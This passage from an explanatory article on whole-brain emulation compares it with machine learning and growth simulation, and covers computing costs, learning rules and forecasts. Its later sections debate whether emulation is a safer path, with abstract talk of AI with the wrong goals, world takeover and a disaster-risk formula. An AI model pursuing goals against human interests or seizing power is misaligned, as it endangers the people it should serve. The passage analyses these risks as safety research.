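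An ordinary simulation updates every synapse about 10,000 times a second, although most neurons fire only a few times a second. An event-driven simulation could avoid much of this work by updating a synapse only when an impulse arrives. A rough estimate from 2026 suggests that this and other savings would reduce the computing requirement to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, including the extra computation for learning. Fewer than 15,000 H100 chips could do that much arithmetic.

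Memory then becomes the bottleneck. The computer must store the state of every synapse, including the idle ones, which takes about 3 to 5 petabytes. At 80 gigabytes a chip, this requires roughly 40,000 to 60,000 chips unless programmers can compress the data. The American supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and performs 1.74 × 10^18 operations a second, so in theory it could barely run such a model.

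In practice the emulation would probably run more slowly than a brain. Chips have to send impulses to one another constantly, and the speed of the links between them has grown by a factor of only 1.4 every two years, while arithmetic speed has grown by a factor of 3. The Fudan simulation used simpler neurons and far fewer synapses, and still ran much slower than real time. The estimate also leaves out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and most chemical signalling, and a model with hundreds of compartments per neuron would need far more computing.

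### Why these models cannot learn

The fly model has no plasticity, because the strength of each synapse is fixed. Input can change the voltages, but they soon return to their resting values, so the model responds to the same situation in the same way the next time, even if its first response led to harm. Real flies can learn from experience. For example, a male courts less after a female has rejected him.

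Short-term changes in synapses would let a model hold a memory for seconds, and activity circulating between neurons might preserve it somewhat longer. Without lasting changes to its synapses, a detailed emulation of an engineer might answer a question using what the engineer already knew. But it could not remember the morning's instructions in the afternoon, so it could not do most human jobs.

Adding a learning rule is easy. A common one, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, changes the strength w of a synapse according to the time Δt between an impulse in the sending neuron and one in the receiving neuron:

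Δw = A e^(−Δt/τ) if the sending neuron fires first, and −B e^(−Δt/τ) if it fires second

Here τ is tens of milliseconds, and A and B set how fast the synapse changes. The rule strengthens connections that may have helped to cause an impulse. Finding the correct rule for each type of synapse is difficult. This simple rule fails to reproduce how synapses respond to bursts of impulses or to different firing rates, and real learning also depends on chemicals such as dopamine, which can signal that something went well. Over days, neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones.

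A small error in a learning rule can also do more damage than a small error in a fixed synapse, because the model applies the rule repeatedly. If active synapses strengthen slightly too easily, they become more active and strengthen further, which may lead to runaway activity. Researchers cannot read the rule from a scan, because the methods that show every synapse destroy the tissue and so capture it at only one moment. To find the rule, they would need to follow many synapses in living tissue for hours or days, under natural patterns of activity.

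### Forecasts

Forecasts in this field have a poor record. In 2011 the researcher David Dalrymple, who was starting a project to simulate the worm, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still unsolved in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012. In 2013 the neuroscientist Henry Markram secured about a billion euros from the European Union to simulate the human brain. Asterisk reports that the project did not meet its goals.

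More recent forecasts put the emulation of a human brain much further off. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, wrote in Asimov Press that the first human brain could run on a computer within the next few decades, probably in the lifetime of his readers. On 21 May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, also estimated a few decades for a human brain and reported that scientists expect complete zebrafish and fruit fly emulations in three to eight years. The institute's article draws on the same report and quotes Schons, so the two forecasts are not independent.

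All these dates depend on money and people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so one large programme could change the pace considerably. The forecast for flies and fish, which ranges from 2029 to 2034, will be the first that can be checked.

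## How does the atomic-scale route compare with other paths to human-level machine intelligence?

Synapse-level emulation and the atomic-scale route both begin with a scan of somebody's brain, but two other paths to human-level machine intelligence don't require one. In machine learning, engineers build a program with billions of adjustable numbers and train it on a very large number of examples until it performs well. In growth simulation, a computer would start from a single cell and calculate how it multiplies and develops into a brain.

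The table compares the four paths. The chip counts for the first two come from a 2026 essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*.

| | Machine learning | Synapse-level emulation | Atomic-scale route | Growth simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory needed | A training method that works | How each type of neuron and synapse behaves and learns | Physics, plus enough biology to repair the scan | How cells divide, move, connect and learn |
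| Measurement | Text, images and other examples | Every synapse in one brain, and some chemistry | About 10^26 atoms | A genome and the contents of an egg cell |
| Computing to run one copy | 8 to 16 H100 chips | 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips | 10^43 FLOP/s, or about 10^29 H100 chips | No good estimate, and years of growth come first |
| What money cannot shorten | Learning from work that takes months to judge | Growing neurons and watching synapses change | Time steps that have to run in order | A simulated childhood |
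| State in late 2026 | Proves theorems and writes software | Partial models of worms and flies | No atomic scan of any brain tissue | Software for growing pieces of tissue |

The atomic-scale route is attractive mainly because its builders would need almost no theory of how thinking works. In 2008 this seemed to set emulation apart from artificial intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom described emulation as a well-defined goal that engineers could apparently reach by extending existing technology, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success.

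Machine learning has since removed most of that advantage, because its engineers do not have to know how reasoning works either. They choose a program's general structure and a training goal, and the ability to reason develops as training adjusts the program's parameters. Emulation still has clearer milestones, such as scanning resolution and simulation speed, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. Reaching them could take a very long time.

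Funding also affects the paths differently. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that extra money could fairly easily buy more scanning or computing, but would do less to fill gaps in neuroscience. Money can buy much of what machine learning needs, including chips, electricity and data. A half-trained or mediocre model can also earn money to fund a better one, while half an atomic scan of a brain would be worth very little. According to the 2026 essay, hundreds of billions of dollars a year now go to AI, and probably only tens of millions to whole-brain emulation.

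### Where machine learning stands

In July 2025, AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving five of the six problems. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best student team solved 11.

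By late 2026 the leading models had gone well beyond contests. They prove new results in mathematics and work for long stretches as programmers.

Whether this already counts as human-level machine intelligence depends on how strictly one defines the term. Machine learning now does some intellectual work that very few people could do, or that no one had managed before, but it does not yet do every desk job that a capable person can. Training is also easier in mathematics and programming because a computer can check much of the work. Progress may be slower on work that takes months to judge, such as running an organisation. Even with these limits, machine learning has done more than emulation, which has not yet done any human intellectual work.

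### Growing a brain in a computer

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk by Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey, who suggested growing a simulated brain from one precursor cell, much as a brain develops in nature. Each simulated cell would follow rules, such as dividing when a chemical signal is strong enough or extending a fibre towards the source of another signal. Bauer works with BioDynaMo, a program that models neural tissue in this way. At the time of the talk, it could not yet spread one simulation across many computers.

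This approach does not require anyone to die or have their brain cut up, and it avoids the damage that preserving brain tissue can cause. Laboratories can also already read a whole human genome cheaply.

But a genome does not list the brain's connections. It has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it holds about 6 × 10^9 bits. The 2026 essay estimates that describing the brain's synapses takes about 100 bits each, or 1.7 × 10^16 bits, which is nearly three million times as much. Genes set the rules by which neurons grow and connect, and chance and experience determine the remaining details of the wiring.

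A perfect growth simulation would therefore produce a newborn baby, not a copy of an adult. For about 20 years, the baby would need a simulated body and people to talk to it and look after it. If the simulation ran five times faster than real life, this would take four years, but its carers would also have to be simulated or replaced by AI.

A simulated newborn would also need the right learning rules from the start. It would know almost nothing, so if it could not learn properly it would never do any intellectual work, whereas an emulated adult who could not learn would still have the adult's knowledge.

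Errors in the rules for growth are just as serious. Producing 86 billion neurons from one cell takes at least 37 rounds of doubling, and an error in a rule would affect every round. The builders could compare the tissue with real embryos, but they could not compare the finished mind with a particular person. Bauer hopes to start with a standard brain and adjust it to match an individual, using data such as EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp. An EEG signal combines the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so the builders could not use it to work out how to adjust single synapses.

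There is also an ethical problem. A failed attempt might produce a conscious child with a severe brain disorder, and researchers would probably fail many times before they succeeded.

Simulating a human's growth atom by atom would avoid the need to understand the biology, but only with a vast amount of computing. A human egg is about a tenth of a millimetre across and contains roughly 5 × 10^16 atoms, nearly 40,000 times as many as the largest atomic simulation so far. Researchers would have to record or reconstruct those atoms, because DNA cannot grow into a person on its own. Simulating twenty years of development would then take about 6 × 10^23 time steps. At 1,000 steps a second, this would last about 20 trillion years, even if the computer could keep up as the number of atoms grew. Simulating growth is therefore much harder to compute than simulating a scanned adult brain, although the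 scan is much easier. Only a version with simple rules for whole cells looks at all practical, and finding those rules would take more biology than any of the other paths.

### How earlier forecasts ranked the paths

Emulation looked like a serious competitor before machine learning pulled ahead. Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) described four scenarios for the period up to 2063 in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, which they submitted in 2013. They thought the most likely scenario was that people would achieve emulation and use it in a moderately cooperative way. Their largest technical uncertainty was whether anyone would develop tiny probes that could collect data from neurons in a living brain.

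Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to put dates on emulation. A Monte Carlo model runs a calculation many times with different random values, to show how uncertain the answer is. In this one, emulation arrives at

T = the latest of (T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

where each T is the date when one requirement is met. For every run, the computer drew random values as follows:

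- The necessary level of detail is centred on detailed electrophysiology, and usually falls within a level or so of it.
- The budget for computing is between a million and a billion dollars.
- The price of computing follows an S-shaped curve, fitted to past prices, that eventually levels off.
- Serious work on scanning starts at some time in the next 30 years, and typically takes about 10 years to succeed.
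- The neuroscience starts at the same time, but how long it takes is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios for the arrival of brain emulation. Among those in which it arrived, the median date was 2064, and the middle half of the dates ran from 2053 to 2080. Only 2.4 per cent of the dates were before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

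These numbers depend heavily on the inputs, many of which were Sandberg's own guesses. An earlier version of the model used different historical computer prices. Its median date was 2059, only five years earlier, but computers never became good enough in 51 per cent of its scenarios, compared with 20 per cent in the later version. Sandberg warned readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes a 50 per cent chance of emulation by 2064 to the 2008 roadmap, but that date comes from the 2014 model and assumes that emulation will arrive at some point.

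The atomic-scale route looks much less promising under the model. Sandberg found that emulation was unlikely to be feasible if it required more than about 10^33 instructions per second, which is roughly enough to model the brain's proteins. An atom-by-atom simulation would need about ten billion times as many.

None of these forecasts compared emulation directly with machine learning, but Nick Bostrom compared it with AI in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, he wrote that AI was fairly likely to come first even if work on emulation went quickly, because researchers could use partial results to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom also expected emulation research to contribute to AI in this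 way, but wrote that nobody knew which path would succeed first.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one answer. None of the respondents from the 100 most cited authors in AI chose whole-brain emulation, while 46 per cent of respondents at conferences on artificial general intelligence did.

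The most cited authors have proved more accurate. Bostrom's ranking also looks right, though machine learning pulled ahead without the help of partial emulations. Artificial neural networks began as a rough imitation of neurons, but according to the 2026 essay, neuroscience now contributes little to progress in AI. The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) expected machine learning to lead for similar reasons. It already existed and was developing, while emulation lacked adequate scanning and computing and had a record of missed goals. They thought that an emulation, if anyone ever built one, would probably come in the distant future or after AI had reached the human level.

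### Could AI build the emulation?

Advanced AI might bring emulation much closer by doing the research. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2008 that powerful AI could greatly accelerate neuroscience. But if human-level machines come first and help to develop emulation, it is no longer a path to human-level machine intelligence. People would want it for other reasons, such as preserving a particular person.

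*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long this would take for synapse-level emulation. It starts the clock when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that matches people at most or all kinds of intellectual work, and assumes that even more capable AI is soon available. Such AI could design experiments, write software and trace neurons almost without delay. The remaining steps are physical:

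1. Find the rules for learning from experiments on laboratory-grown human neurons, which take one to three months to mature. One batch to find the rules and another to check them would take three to six months, and if simulations could not replace many of the experiments, the work would take six to twelve.
2. Scan and emulate at least one mouse, and compare its behaviour with a real mouse's. This would take two to four months.
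3. Preserve, scan and reconstruct a human brain, which would take another two to four months.

Each step depends on the one before, so together they take between 7 and 20 months. The essay gives more than a year as a realistic figure and about six months as a very optimistic one, which assumes that everything works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment.

Extra money could speed up the scanning, but preparing the tissue would still take several weeks. A one-year human scan would require about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, and a three-month scan about four times as many. The scan also destroys the brain, so the researchers could not go back if they later discovered that they should have marked another protein. A careful team would therefore want to practise on many mice, and perhaps on monkeys.

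The estimate of at least a year is a reasonable guess, but no one has carried out even the mouse step. It may still be too short, because checking long-term behaviour takes time. Even at five times normal speed, observing how an emulation remembers and behaves over a year takes more than two months. The estimate could also be too long, because AI could find simulation methods that make most of the work on living neurons unnecessary.

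Without help from AGI, the wait would be much longer. In a passage quoted in the essay, Max Schons guessed that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He allowed that the costs could be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. Schons doubted that AI would speed up the whole project much, because it involves dozens of sequential steps, many of which depend on chemistry and biological tissue. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome was far more optimistic at the 2023 workshop, where he discussed uploading a human brain within five years, but more than three years later there is still no complete map of a mouse brain.

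### Which atomic-scale obstacles could AI remove?

The estimate of about a year does not apply to the atomic-scale route, which faces problems that faster research would not necessarily solve. AI could help most with the software, by writing programs that repair a damaged scan and by improving the formulas for the forces between atoms, a task for which researchers already use machine learning.

The scan is harder, because better AI would not stop an electron beam from breaking the molecules it passes through, and AI could not average many images of an arrangement of atoms that exists only once. AI might design machines that take a frozen brain apart molecule by molecule, but people or robots would have to build and test them, and nobody can say how long that would take. Recording atoms is also much more demanding than recording synapses, and the 2026 essay expresses doubt that even superintelligent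 AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would find a fundamentally better way to record synapses, though it discusses molecular machines only in passing.

Computing faces firmer limits. Even if AI found a way to do the simulation with a millionth of the operations, an ordinary computer would still use at least 1,400 times as much power as humanity does now. To run the simulation on one megawatt, the original number of operations would have to be cut by a factor of about 3 × 10^16. Reversible computers might escape this limit on power, but they would still have to run the time steps in order.

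AI has improved too quickly to rule out its finding a shortcut this large. But the most likely shortcut is a reliable way to tell which molecular details don't affect behaviour, and once AI had found that, nobody would have a reason to simulate every atom. Better AI would therefore make synapse-level emulation more practical and would probably make the atomic version unnecessary.

### The case for emulation as a safer kind of AI

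Some people would pursue emulation even if it were slower, because they think it would be safer. Engineers do not fully control the goals a trained AI develops, and a very capable AI with the wrong goals could be dangerous. An emulated person would begin with human values, such as compassion and a sense of fairness, without anyone having to define them for a computer.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, gives further reasons to prefer emulation. A brain tolerates small faults, so small mistakes in copying one might do little harm. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about recognising antisocial people and could examine an emulation in similar ways. A single emulation would also be unlikely to take over the world, since none of the billions of people already in it has done so.

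Eth thinks neuromorphic AI would be the most dangerous kind, because it would be as messy and hard to understand as a brain but might lack human compassion. A full emulation would be even messier, but it would have that compassion. On this view, safety does not rise steadily as a machine becomes more like a brain, and the worst result of an emulation project might be to stop partway.

Bostrom also argues that AI designed from scratch can probably become more powerful than any emulation, so people would have to face its arrival sooner or later. If emulations came first, there would be two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth replies that the second transition would be safer if intelligent and ethical emulations designed the AI, especially if they could think much faster than people.

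Who is right depends on the size of the risks. Let e be the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in disaster, and a the chance that AI built by ordinary people does. If emulations would reduce the second risk to b, it is safer to have them first only if

e + (1 − e)b < a

Suppose a is 20 per cent and emulations would halve it to 10 per cent. Developing emulations first is then safer only if their own risk is below about 11 per cent. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, so the formula does not settle which order is safer, but it shows that emulations would have to be both fairly safe and very helpful.

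### Objections to the safety case

*Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, lists some basic doubts about the safety case. People are often unkind, so a human mind may not be a good starting point. An emulation might also do useful work without being accurate enough to keep the person's values. Since drugs and small genetic differences can change personality, the 2026 essay warns that an uploaded person might be "effectively drunk or insane".

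An emulation is also a computer file, so somebody else could copy or alter it. Participants in the Foresight Institute workshop worried about security failures and the mistreatment of conscious emulations. If companies chose which people to copy, they might prefer the most productive workers to the most ethical ones. Eth acknowledges this problem, drawing on the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which describes a highly competitive economy of emulated workers. Making an emulation much more intelligent than the original person would change it far more than any drug changes a person, and nobody could predict the effects on its values.

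The same essay argues that people can understand AI systems better than emulations, because engineers can see more of what happens inside AI systems and will have tested them far more. The first reason is not entirely convincing, because an emulation's builders could also record every simulated neuron, and seeing all the numbers in a system does not mean understanding them. The difference in testing matters more, because many people already work with AI systems every day.

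Research on emulation could also speed up the AI it is supposed to make safer. According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, solving almost every problem in emulation would be very good for humanity, but solving between 5 and 95 per cent of them would be quite bad. Scientists would understand some of the brain's methods long before they could copy a whole brain, and other people would use those methods to build more powerful AI. The essay also objects to filling gaps in a brain model with machine learning, because the resulting system might behave like the person for 30 seconds, then slowly become less human as its artificial learning rules took effect.

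A commenter on the LessWrong version of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* agreed with much of this but made an exception for mapping the connections in whole brains, which he expected to do more good than harm. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that the effect on AI would be small in any case, estimating that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by an average of about a day. That figure would be far too low if the research revealed an important method that AI developers had missed.

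The atomic-scale route would avoid some of these objections. Its builders would not need machine learning to guess how synapses change during learning, and partial progress would mostly produce better microscopes and chemical simulations rather than methods of thinking that other developers could use. But these advantages matter little because nobody knows how to complete the route.

Even synapse-level emulations would be few and expensive. The 2026 essay's central estimate is that each would need 20,000 H100 chips, which would cost $40,000 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. All the world's AI computing at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, and 1 per cent of it could run 20. The chips needed for one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

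Emulations would not run fast enough to make up for their cost. Eth's hope that they could solve safety problems quickly relies on Hanson's estimate that they would typically think about 1,000 times faster than people. The 2026 essay puts the limit at about five times. Its model updates every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, so running ten times faster than a brain would leave 10 microseconds for each update, but each chip would need about 11 microseconds for the neuron calculations alone. At five times normal speed, each update could take 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals.

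An hour of an emulation's thinking would then cost between $8,000 and $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much as hiring a senior professional at $200 an hour. A leading AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. Programmers may find ways to compress the emulation, and chips will become cheaper, but cheaper chips would also lower the cost of other AI.

Emulations could still be useful for safety if governments agreed to stop developing more powerful AI and kept to the agreement long enough for somebody to build an emulation. Without a halt, AI would continue to improve during the year or more that it took to build the first one. The 2026 essay gives a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful in principle, and then a 10 per cent chance that international politics would allow such a halt, which makes 1 per cent for both. The two 10 per cent figures are little more than guesses.
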